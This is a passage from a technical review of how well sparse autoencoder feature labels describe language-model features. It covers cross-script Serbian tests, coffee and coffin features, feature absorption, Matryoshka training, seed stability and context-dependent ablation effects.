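Sparse autoencoder features should be easier to label than BERT's neurons, because each is inactive on most texts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives some encouraging examples. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone, but some of its features were active on images. A feature for security vulnerabilities was active both on general discussion of them and on code that contained one. The paper describes these observations as very preliminary.

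Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, to test how far feature labels generalise. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script. Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational texts and travel guides in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers had checked and corrected. The model was Gemma 3 27B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features at each layer.

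For each pair of texts, Karne compared the sets of features, $A$ and $B$, that were active at the final token:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if each text activates 22 features, an overlap of 0.39 means the texts share about 12, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share about 5.

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
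|---|---|
| Script only | 0.73 |
| Wording only | 0.63 |
| Language, but not script | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share far more features than two unrelated sentences do. Their overlap reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is good evidence for the invariantist view, since it suggests that many features depend on what a sentence means rather than how it is written.

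Karne then examined the labels of individual features, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features. The test included only features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject rather than a spelling or a language. Karne counted a miss when such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

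| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian sentences on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They also missed sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as sentences in Latin script, a difference that can't come from the meaning. The labels don't indicate either difference. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of the pages in a large public web crawl, while Serbian accounts for less than 0.3%, and people seem to write it online mostly in Latin script.

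The fourfold difference probably overstates the problem. Karne notes that the English figures are inflated, because the test included only features that were active on the English originals. The test would also count a feature as a miss if it was active on the Serbian word for mice but inactive by the end of the sentence. The way the features were selected doesn't bias the comparison between the two scripts, and misses of this kind should affect both scripts about equally.

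Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but that only 58% of the missed sentences even partly contained the labelled concept. For example, a feature labelled "mice" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, so its label is too broad. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands, as one would expect from its label. But it was active on the English and Russian versions, so its label is too narrow.

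Neither kind of failure supports contextualism. Invariantism is a claim about the occasions when a feature is active, so a feature that is inactive on Serbian text is not a counterexample. "Mice, mainly in languages common in the training data" would be a clumsy label, but it could be true in every context. Karne also mentions that a more general feature may become active in place of the missing one, so the model might still represent the content.

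Labels can be too broad within English as well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model sees 15 texts that activate a feature and writes similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Some features had a clear pattern in the texts that activated them most strongly but only moderate or low sensitivity. In preliminary trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the language model received the feature's label along with the examples.

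### Coffee, poison and coffins

More than 150 features across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B have labels that mention coffee. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt tested how well such labels describe the features.

One feature in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", roughly fits its label. It is active on the word "coffee" in ordinary sentences, on its own, and even after a string of nonsense. It is also active on passages about coffee in German and Japanese, but misses some specialist terms such as "ristretto" and "crema".

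Two other features depend much more on the surrounding words. The feature labeled "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison". The one labeled "Topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa". The labels don't indicate which of the three features need a particular context.

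This is a fault in the labels, not evidence that the features change their meaning. The label for drinks is too broad, because it covers "coffee" alone, and too narrow, because it leaves out poison. The label "something to drink, after words such as 'cup of'" would cover both the coffee and the poison. The feature that is active on "Africa" may always represent that the text is about coffee.

The feature that gave the paper its title is in layer 29 and is labeled "references to coffee". It is active on the token "coff", which is part of both "coffeeshop" and "coffins" in the researchers' test passage. The word "coffee" is usually a single token, and the feature was not active on the coffee terms in another passage about coffee. When the researchers turned the feature down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" rather than "coffin", using a different word for the same object.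 When they turned it up after "My favorite drink is", the model wrote "coffee".

The short label "words that begin with coff" covers both results, though a contextualist could instead say that the feature stands for coffins at funerals and coffee in conversations about drinks. The original label gave a subject where it should have given a spelling. The same seems to be true of a feature labelled as being about Morocco, which is also active on "morsel" and "morals" and made the model write "morning" when the researchers turned it up. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is active on photographic exposure too, so "the word exposure" would be a better label. In layer 1, the labelling model included the coffins in its label, "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". This kind of disjunction makes invariantism trivial, and a shared spelling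 is a likely explanation here too.

Labels also described the differences between similar features poorly. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to match each label, such as "barista" and "latte art" for the feature about cafés. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. Some labels were much worse, such as one about climate change for a feature that was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

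These cases show that a badly wrong label can look as plausible as an accurate one. The researchers selected the cases to show that failures are easy to find, so they can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

### Steering the coffee features

Ronge and colleagues also tested how the features affect the model's output. They steered the model by multiplying a feature's direction by a number, the steering coefficient, and adding the result to the residual stream. With a coefficient of 2, the well-behaved coffee feature changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product that comes mainly from Brazil.

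Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee" but had different effects. With a coefficient of 5, the layer 6 feature made the model repeat "coffee" with hardly any grammar, while the layer 19 feature produced a fluent paragraph about coffee. The layer 29 feature, "coff", left the margarita in place until the coefficient reached 10. A reader who knew only the label could not have predicted which feature would work or how strongly to apply it.

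Other results didn't match the label. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, but a cup of hot tea at 6. When the researchers asked for an example of a bird, a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

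Some of this may be noise. The model samples its words partly at random, and the researchers used one fixed random seed, so a slight push could change baseball to soccer even if the feature has nothing to do with soccer. The robin is less likely to be noise because it appeared at three strengths. It shows that a label written from activating texts may not describe what the feature does to the output, but it doesn't show that the feature means different things in different contexts, because the prompt was the same each time.

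### Questions that have no answer

A label can also fail because a researcher finds a feature for a concept in one kind of text and assumes it represents that concept in general. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, which is whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They chose it because it takes different forms in different subjects. For example, a question about a passage is unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a calculation is unanswerable if it uses an undefined variable.

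The researchers searched dictionaries of 131,000 Gemma 2 features for those that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions. They then tested these features on equations, yes/no questions, a second set of passages, and questions about the ages of real actors and invented people.

On SQuAD, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe that read the whole activation. Elsewhere, several features did well on equations, a few did well on the other passages and on celebrities, and all did badly on yes/no questions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes these results in its conference abstract as ranging from "almost random to outperforming residual stream probes". The ordinary probe was also unreliable and did badly on celebrities.

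Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so small changes in wording don't explain why the labels failed to hold on other datasets. The dictionary did contain suitable features. Heindrich and colleagues found at least one with an accuracy above 80% for every dataset, but the good ones for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities differed from those they had found with SQuAD. Combining several of the SQuAD features worked no better on new datasets than using the best single one.

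The label "answerable question" would have been too broad for the best SQuAD feature, which may represent something narrower, such as that the passage mentions the detail the question asks about. If so, answerability would resemble one of the dataset-level concepts of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show that the feature represents something else in equations, because the researchers measured only how well it predicted answerability there.

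The method may also make some features, and therefore their labels, look worse than they are. The researchers fitted a scale and a cut-off for each feature on SQuAD and kept both for the other datasets. Suppose a feature averages 5 on answerable SQuAD questions and 1 on unanswerable ones, so the cut-off is 3. If it averages 9 on answerable equations and 6 on unanswerable ones, it still separates the two kinds, but nearly all the equations are above the cut-off and the accuracy falls to about 50%.

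### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

Automatic scores meant to identify bad labels can be high even when there is little to discover. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number of similar size. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

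Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The main test was fuzzing, in which the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and only the control was close to guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

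A random network can have accurate labels because it still treats the same token in a similar way each time. If "river" always produces a similar vector, an autoencoder can learn a feature for it, and the label "the word river" will predict the feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues also show that a random layer need not destroy the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of concepts that are mostly absent, $D$ contains their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix of weights $W$ gives

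$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This has the same form but with new directions, so the sparse structure may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

To see whether the features were of the same kind, the researchers measured how widely each one's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

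The entropy, measured in bits, is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Training had therefore made a difference that the average scores didn't reveal. Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

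A high score is thus evidence for the activation claim on texts like those in the test, and for little else. In the random network, "the word river" may perfectly describe when the feature is active, but on a teleosemantic view the feature doesn't represent the word, because no training has given it a function. A high average score is also weak evidence for fixed labels in general. Features for single words are the easiest to label for every context, because a word is spelled the same in a recipe and an obituary. If they account for much of the average, the score is little evidence about the abstract features whose labels are in dispute.

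In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They restricted the feature directions to random values in some versions and the activation patterns in others. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better at changing the model's output through their features (0.73 against 0.72). This is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues found when people read the sentences that most activated random directions.

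Better tests are possible when people have already marked where each concept occurs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several scores on autoencoders for an image model. One common score for monosemanticity was nearly the same for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Scores that matched features to the concepts people had marked in the images were much lower for the untrained and random versions. But this method can only test for concepts that people marked, in the images they collected.

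## How a feature's meaning depends on the other features in its dictionary

The labels for mice and coffee failed on particular kinds of text. A label can also fail on a single ordinary word, because another feature in the same dictionary activates on that word instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct answer is never in doubt. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's activation at "dog". They then searched dictionaries published by Google DeepMind to find the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

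In a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 is the closest match for the first letter S. It is active on most words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe for the first letter S classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the probe's direction to the reconstruction as feature 6510 does when active. Ablating feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature.

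The label "starts with S" therefore has an exception that the feature's strongest examples don't show. The label "short" is incomplete too, because feature 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. The missing activation on "short" breaks the activation claim, though, like the misses on Serbian text, it isn't a counterexample to invariantism. Anyone who concluded that a word doesn't start with S because the feature was inactive would be wrong in this case.

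### Why training rewards the exception

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a direction $t$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is $s + t$ on "short" and $s$ on other S words. Suppose 5% of tokens are "short" and 20% are other S words.

An autoencoder could learn one feature for each direction. Both would be active at "short" with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty would be 2. Alternatively, the "short" feature could have the combined direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the length at 1. With an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, this feature rebuilds $s+t$ by itself. The S feature can then stay inactive, and the penalty is about 1.41.

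| | Penalty at other S words (20%) | Penalty at "short" (5%) | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | 1 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 | 0.27 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The S feature needs an encoder row that gives 1 on $s$ and 0 on $s+t$. The row $s-t$ does this, so the exception for "short" is part of the feature's own weights.

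Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which directions can have any length. If $p_{10}$ is the probability that only the general concept is present, $p_{11}$ the probability that both are, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the average penalty is

$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest activations have no such penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the $K$ places for another activation.

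The researchers confirmed the argument by training an autoencoder with four features on artificial data containing four concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. When the strength of the general concept varied, absorption was sometimes partial. The general feature activated at 1.00 when its concept occurred alone and at 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. Anyone who defends fixed labels by ignoring weak activations would therefore ignore some clear instances of the concept.

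To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates the problem because it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several features.

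### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a general one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to identify and have accurate labels. Absorption is a problem because the general feature survives and looks intact.

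The label that fits a feature can depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small language model, which had been trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. The label "female words" therefore fits the first feature better than the second.

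Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true units. They compared dictionaries for GPT-2 Small by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated information already there. They found that small dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

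Large dictionaries have a different fault, because many of their features are combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the directions of 49,152 features from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four parts per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German, and words starting with a capital E. To check that the parts were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the features remained unexplained.

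Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. "Einstein" may be an accurate label in the large dictionary, but the Einstein feature also contains some of what the model represents as German, and someone looking for all of that would need to know this.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

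Bussmann and colleagues changed the training so that general features have to work without help from specific ones. Their design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

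$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $M$ is the list of group sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

In the "short" example, suppose the S feature is in the smallest group and the "short" feature is not. If the S feature is inactive at "short", the smallest group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is the squared length of $s+t$, which is 2. If the S feature is active, only $t$ is missing and the squared error is 1. Absorption therefore incurs a penalty that ordinary training doesn't impose.

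The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token. The Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that limits the average number of active features. It used an average of one feature per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general feature for female names that was active on both. Matryoshka training gave a slightly worse reconstruction, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer.

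More training data is not a substitute for this change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million, and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption.

### Features that occur in clusters

A reader may need to consider several features together to understand one token, even when each feature has a reasonable label. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups of features in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They measured how much each pair of features overlapped in the tokens that activated them, using the same ratio as Karne. They then removed the weaker links between features until no connected group had more than 200 members.

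One cluster of features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. Feature 12257 is active in all of these phrases, feature 15441 responds to phrases like "some of", and feature 12649 responds to phrases like "all of". Intermediate quantities activate both 15441 and 12649, and their relative strength indicates the amount. When 15441 is stronger, the phrase is usually something like "many of", which no single feature in the cluster stands for. When 12649 is stronger, the phrase is more like "almost all of".

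The facts fit a fixed meaning for the "some of" feature, although a contextualist could also say that it means something different when the "all of" feature is active beside it. A ship sailing north-east is moving both north and east, and "north" means the same as it does for a ship sailing due north. If feature 15441 always pulls towards the lower end of a scale of quantities, its contribution is the same in every phrase. "Some of" is still a poor label for it, because the feature is active in "almost all of", where the text doesn't say "some of". Clarke and colleagues found that the features in their clusters remained largely interpretable individually.

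Clusters became smaller and less common as dictionaries grew, which suggests that they come from having too few features. With more features, the autoencoder can presumably dedicate one to "many of". But using a larger dictionary to avoid reading features in groups usually increases absorption, at least with standard training.

The directions of two features don't reveal whether they need to be read together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ by

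$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active on the same token, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. Two features with an overlap of 0.5 don't interact if they are never active on the same token. If both are active on 10% of tokens, with an average product of 2, their interaction is 0.1. The measure describes how the features' contributions add up in the reconstruction, so a large value doesn't show that either feature's meaning has changed.

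### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If dictionaries contained the model's true units, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, but with different seeds. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

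Only 42% of the features were shared. An earlier post by EleutherAI, where both researchers work, put the figure at 53%. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to letters inside longer words. EleutherAI's post suggested that different seeds might lead to different absorptions. Paulo and Belrose later doubted that this was the main cause of the mismatch, because longer training and fewer active features tend to make absorption worse, yet both made dictionaries agree more.

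In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that this pessimism is premature and that researchers should routinely measure how well separate training runs agree. They also pair the features of two dictionaries, but they report the average similarity of the pairs. With a suitable design, the average was about 0.80 on language-model activations and about 0.97 on artificial data. They support their argument with a theorem. If every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, no two such sums give the same vector, and the data cover enough combinations, then any two dictionaries that fit the data perfectly have the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

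The 0.80 and the 42% are compatible because the first is an average similarity and the second is a share of matched features. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would lack a close match. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. They also compared several designs.

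| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The older design with a penalty is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's findings. But Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions of their artificial data much better than the older design did, so a result on artificial data may not carry over to a language model.

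Longer training helped only up to a point, and in the TopK design the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The amount of training data affects stability more than reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller training runs with their run on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although even the smallest run reconstructed the activations nearly as well.

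Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same region of activation space, so these features are not just noise. They also found that the autoencoders divide this region differently. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point in a field exactly without sharing an axis, if one measures distances north and east and the other measures distances north-east and north-west.

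### A defect of the tool, or meaning by contrast

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits. Their case is strong for absorption, because the activation at "short" contains the S direction and the model uses it, so the exception comes from the dictionary rather than the model. A modest change in training also removes most such exceptions.

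On another reading, a feature's meaning depends partly on how it contrasts with the other features in its dictionary, much as "warm" covers a narrower range for a speaker who also has the word "hot". The encoder row $s-t$ literally makes this contrast by subtracting the direction of "short" from the direction of S. When Paulo and Belrose describe the search for features as looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, they come close to this view. It also helps explain splitting, where one dictionary has a single feature for punctuation and another has separate features for commas and full stops. Both dictionaries can be accurate, and better training can't determine which is right for every purpose.

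Even if a feature's content depends on its contrast with other features, contextualism doesn't follow, because the dictionary is the same for every input. Contextualism doesn't follow from holism for the same reason. The label "starts with S, unless a more specific feature fires on the word instead" could be true of feature 6510 everywhere. The label is shorter than a list of exceptions, but nobody can apply it without knowing the other features. It may also be false of the nearest feature in another dictionary.

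Better training could make dictionaries trained from different random seeds agree, but agreement alone doesn't show that they contain the model's own units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce feature absorption, doesn't guarantee the same features from run to run. Fixing absorption therefore doesn't ensure that the features no longer depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used one seed for all the dictionaries it published for Gemma 2, which may explain some of the agreement that other researchers had found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

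Still, agreement between different seeds is evidence that features reflect something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had high-scoring labels. In the trained model, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Labels of unstable features mention a substring, or part of a word, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Labels about spelling are among the easiest to apply in every text, but they often belong to features that another training run would not have produced.

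## Whether a feature has the same effect on the output in every context

A feature may affect the output differently in different contexts, even if every training run finds it and its label predicts its activations perfectly. A sparse autoencoder feature adds the same decoder direction to the reconstruction whenever it is active, but later layers turn that direction into a change in the logits, and they don't have to do so in the same way every time. A feature labeled "coffee" may therefore have a different effect on the output in a recipe than in an obituary.

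### How one direction can have different effects

Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ its activation. Ablating the feature changes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by

$$\hat{x}_{-j} - \hat{x} = -f_j\, d_j$$

Only the number $f_j$ depends on the text, so the change may be larger in one context than in another, but it always lies along the same line.

Now let $\phi_c$ stand for everything the model does between this point and the logits in context $c$. The effect of removing the feature is

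$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c(\hat{x} - f_j\, d_j) - \phi_c(\hat{x})$$

If $\phi_c$ multiplied its input by the same matrix $A$ in every context, the effect would be $-f_j A d_j$, which again has a fixed direction. This is roughly true of the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, which is why the Arabic feature's effect grew in proportion to its activation. In a deeper model, $\phi_c$ includes more attention heads and neurons, and their response to the feature depends on the rest of the text.

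Suppose a coffee feature has activation $f = 2$ at one token in a recipe and at one token in an obituary, so ablation removes the same vector from both. The feature's direction raises the logit of "coffee" by $f/2$. Two neurons in a later layer also combine $f$ with $r$, the model's information about the kind of text, which is 1 in the recipe and −1 in the obituary. One neuron adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(f + r - 2)$ to the logit of "espresso", and the other adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - r - 2)$ to the logit of "funeral".

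In the recipe, the espresso neuron computes 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, while the funeral neuron computes 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. In the obituary, the two results are swapped. Without the feature, neither neuron is active in either text.

| Change after ablation | "coffee" | "espresso" | "funeral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Obituary | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The cosine similarity between the feature's effects in the two texts is only 0.5. Its direct effect on the logits is the same in both texts, but its effect through the neurons is completely different.

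Normalization also makes a feature's effect depend on context, because the model rescales the whole vector to a standard size before the unembedding. If the feature contributes 3 in its own direction and everything else contributes 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 5, and the feature's share of the rescaled vector is 3/5, or 0.6. If everything else contributes 40, the feature's share is only 0.07. In the first case, removing the feature also increases the share of everything else from 0.8 to 1, which changes the logits of tokens unrelated to the feature.

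Attention also makes a feature's effect depend on context. An attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it can attend to. If a feature raises one token's score, the weights change a lot when that score is close to the highest of the others, but hardly at all when another token's score is much higher.

### Removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much features' effects vary across contexts in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used three kinds of autoencoder (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with about 65,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. They removed one feature at a time and recorded the change in all the logits, as in the formula for $\Delta_j^{(c)}$. They compared the result with the output from the full reconstruction rather than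 from the model's original activation, so that the autoencoder's own errors would not count as effects of the feature.

They repeated this in up to 64 contexts per feature and left out features with fewer than eight usable ones. They then rescaled each effect to length 1, which leaves only its direction, $v_i$, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

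A score of 1 means that removing the feature moves the logits in the same direction every time. The coffee feature in the example would score 0.5. Hoang and colleagues required a score of at least 0.8 to say that a feature's effects formed a single ray. For features that scored lower, they checked whether the effects pointed in two opposite directions, formed several tight groups, or lay within a small number of dimensions. If none of these patterns fitted and the effects spread widely, they called the effects diffuse.

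They expected the answer to depend on the feature's function, and used the programming terms "value" and "pointer" to describe two kinds of feature. A value-like feature carries the same information wherever it is active. For example, a feature for Paris might carry the same information in a question about capitals as in a list of tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports the same operation each time, such as copying, but what is copied depends on the text.

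To find pointer-like features, the researchers wrote 50,000 prompts for each of four tasks and used only prompts that the model answered correctly. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and repeat the word that followed it. In another, called Word Content, it had to notice a pair of trigger words among distractors and give the label the prompt had assigned to them, for example "find" for "produce" and "smell". The third used rules about invented words, for example that every storpist is a stopin. The fourth was translation, which is a mixed case because the prompt sets the task but the model must already know the foreign word. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's prompts and was similarly reliable across nearly all the task's templates and sets of examples.

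The test of value-like features used questions about which country a city is in. An automatic search looked for features that could be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris to make the model answer "Japan" without changing its answers about the city's language or continent.

### Few features have a single direction of effect

The search for pointer-like features produced 239 selections, counting a feature once for each task it qualified for. In 159 of these, the effects matched none of the patterns, even loosely, and Hoang and colleagues make no claim about them. The effects were diffuse in 74 of the other 80, lay within a few dimensions in three and formed a ray in three.

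The value-like features were much more numerous, and their effects were more orderly:

| Effects of removing the feature | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Two opposite directions | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several tight groups | 0 | 11 | 1 |
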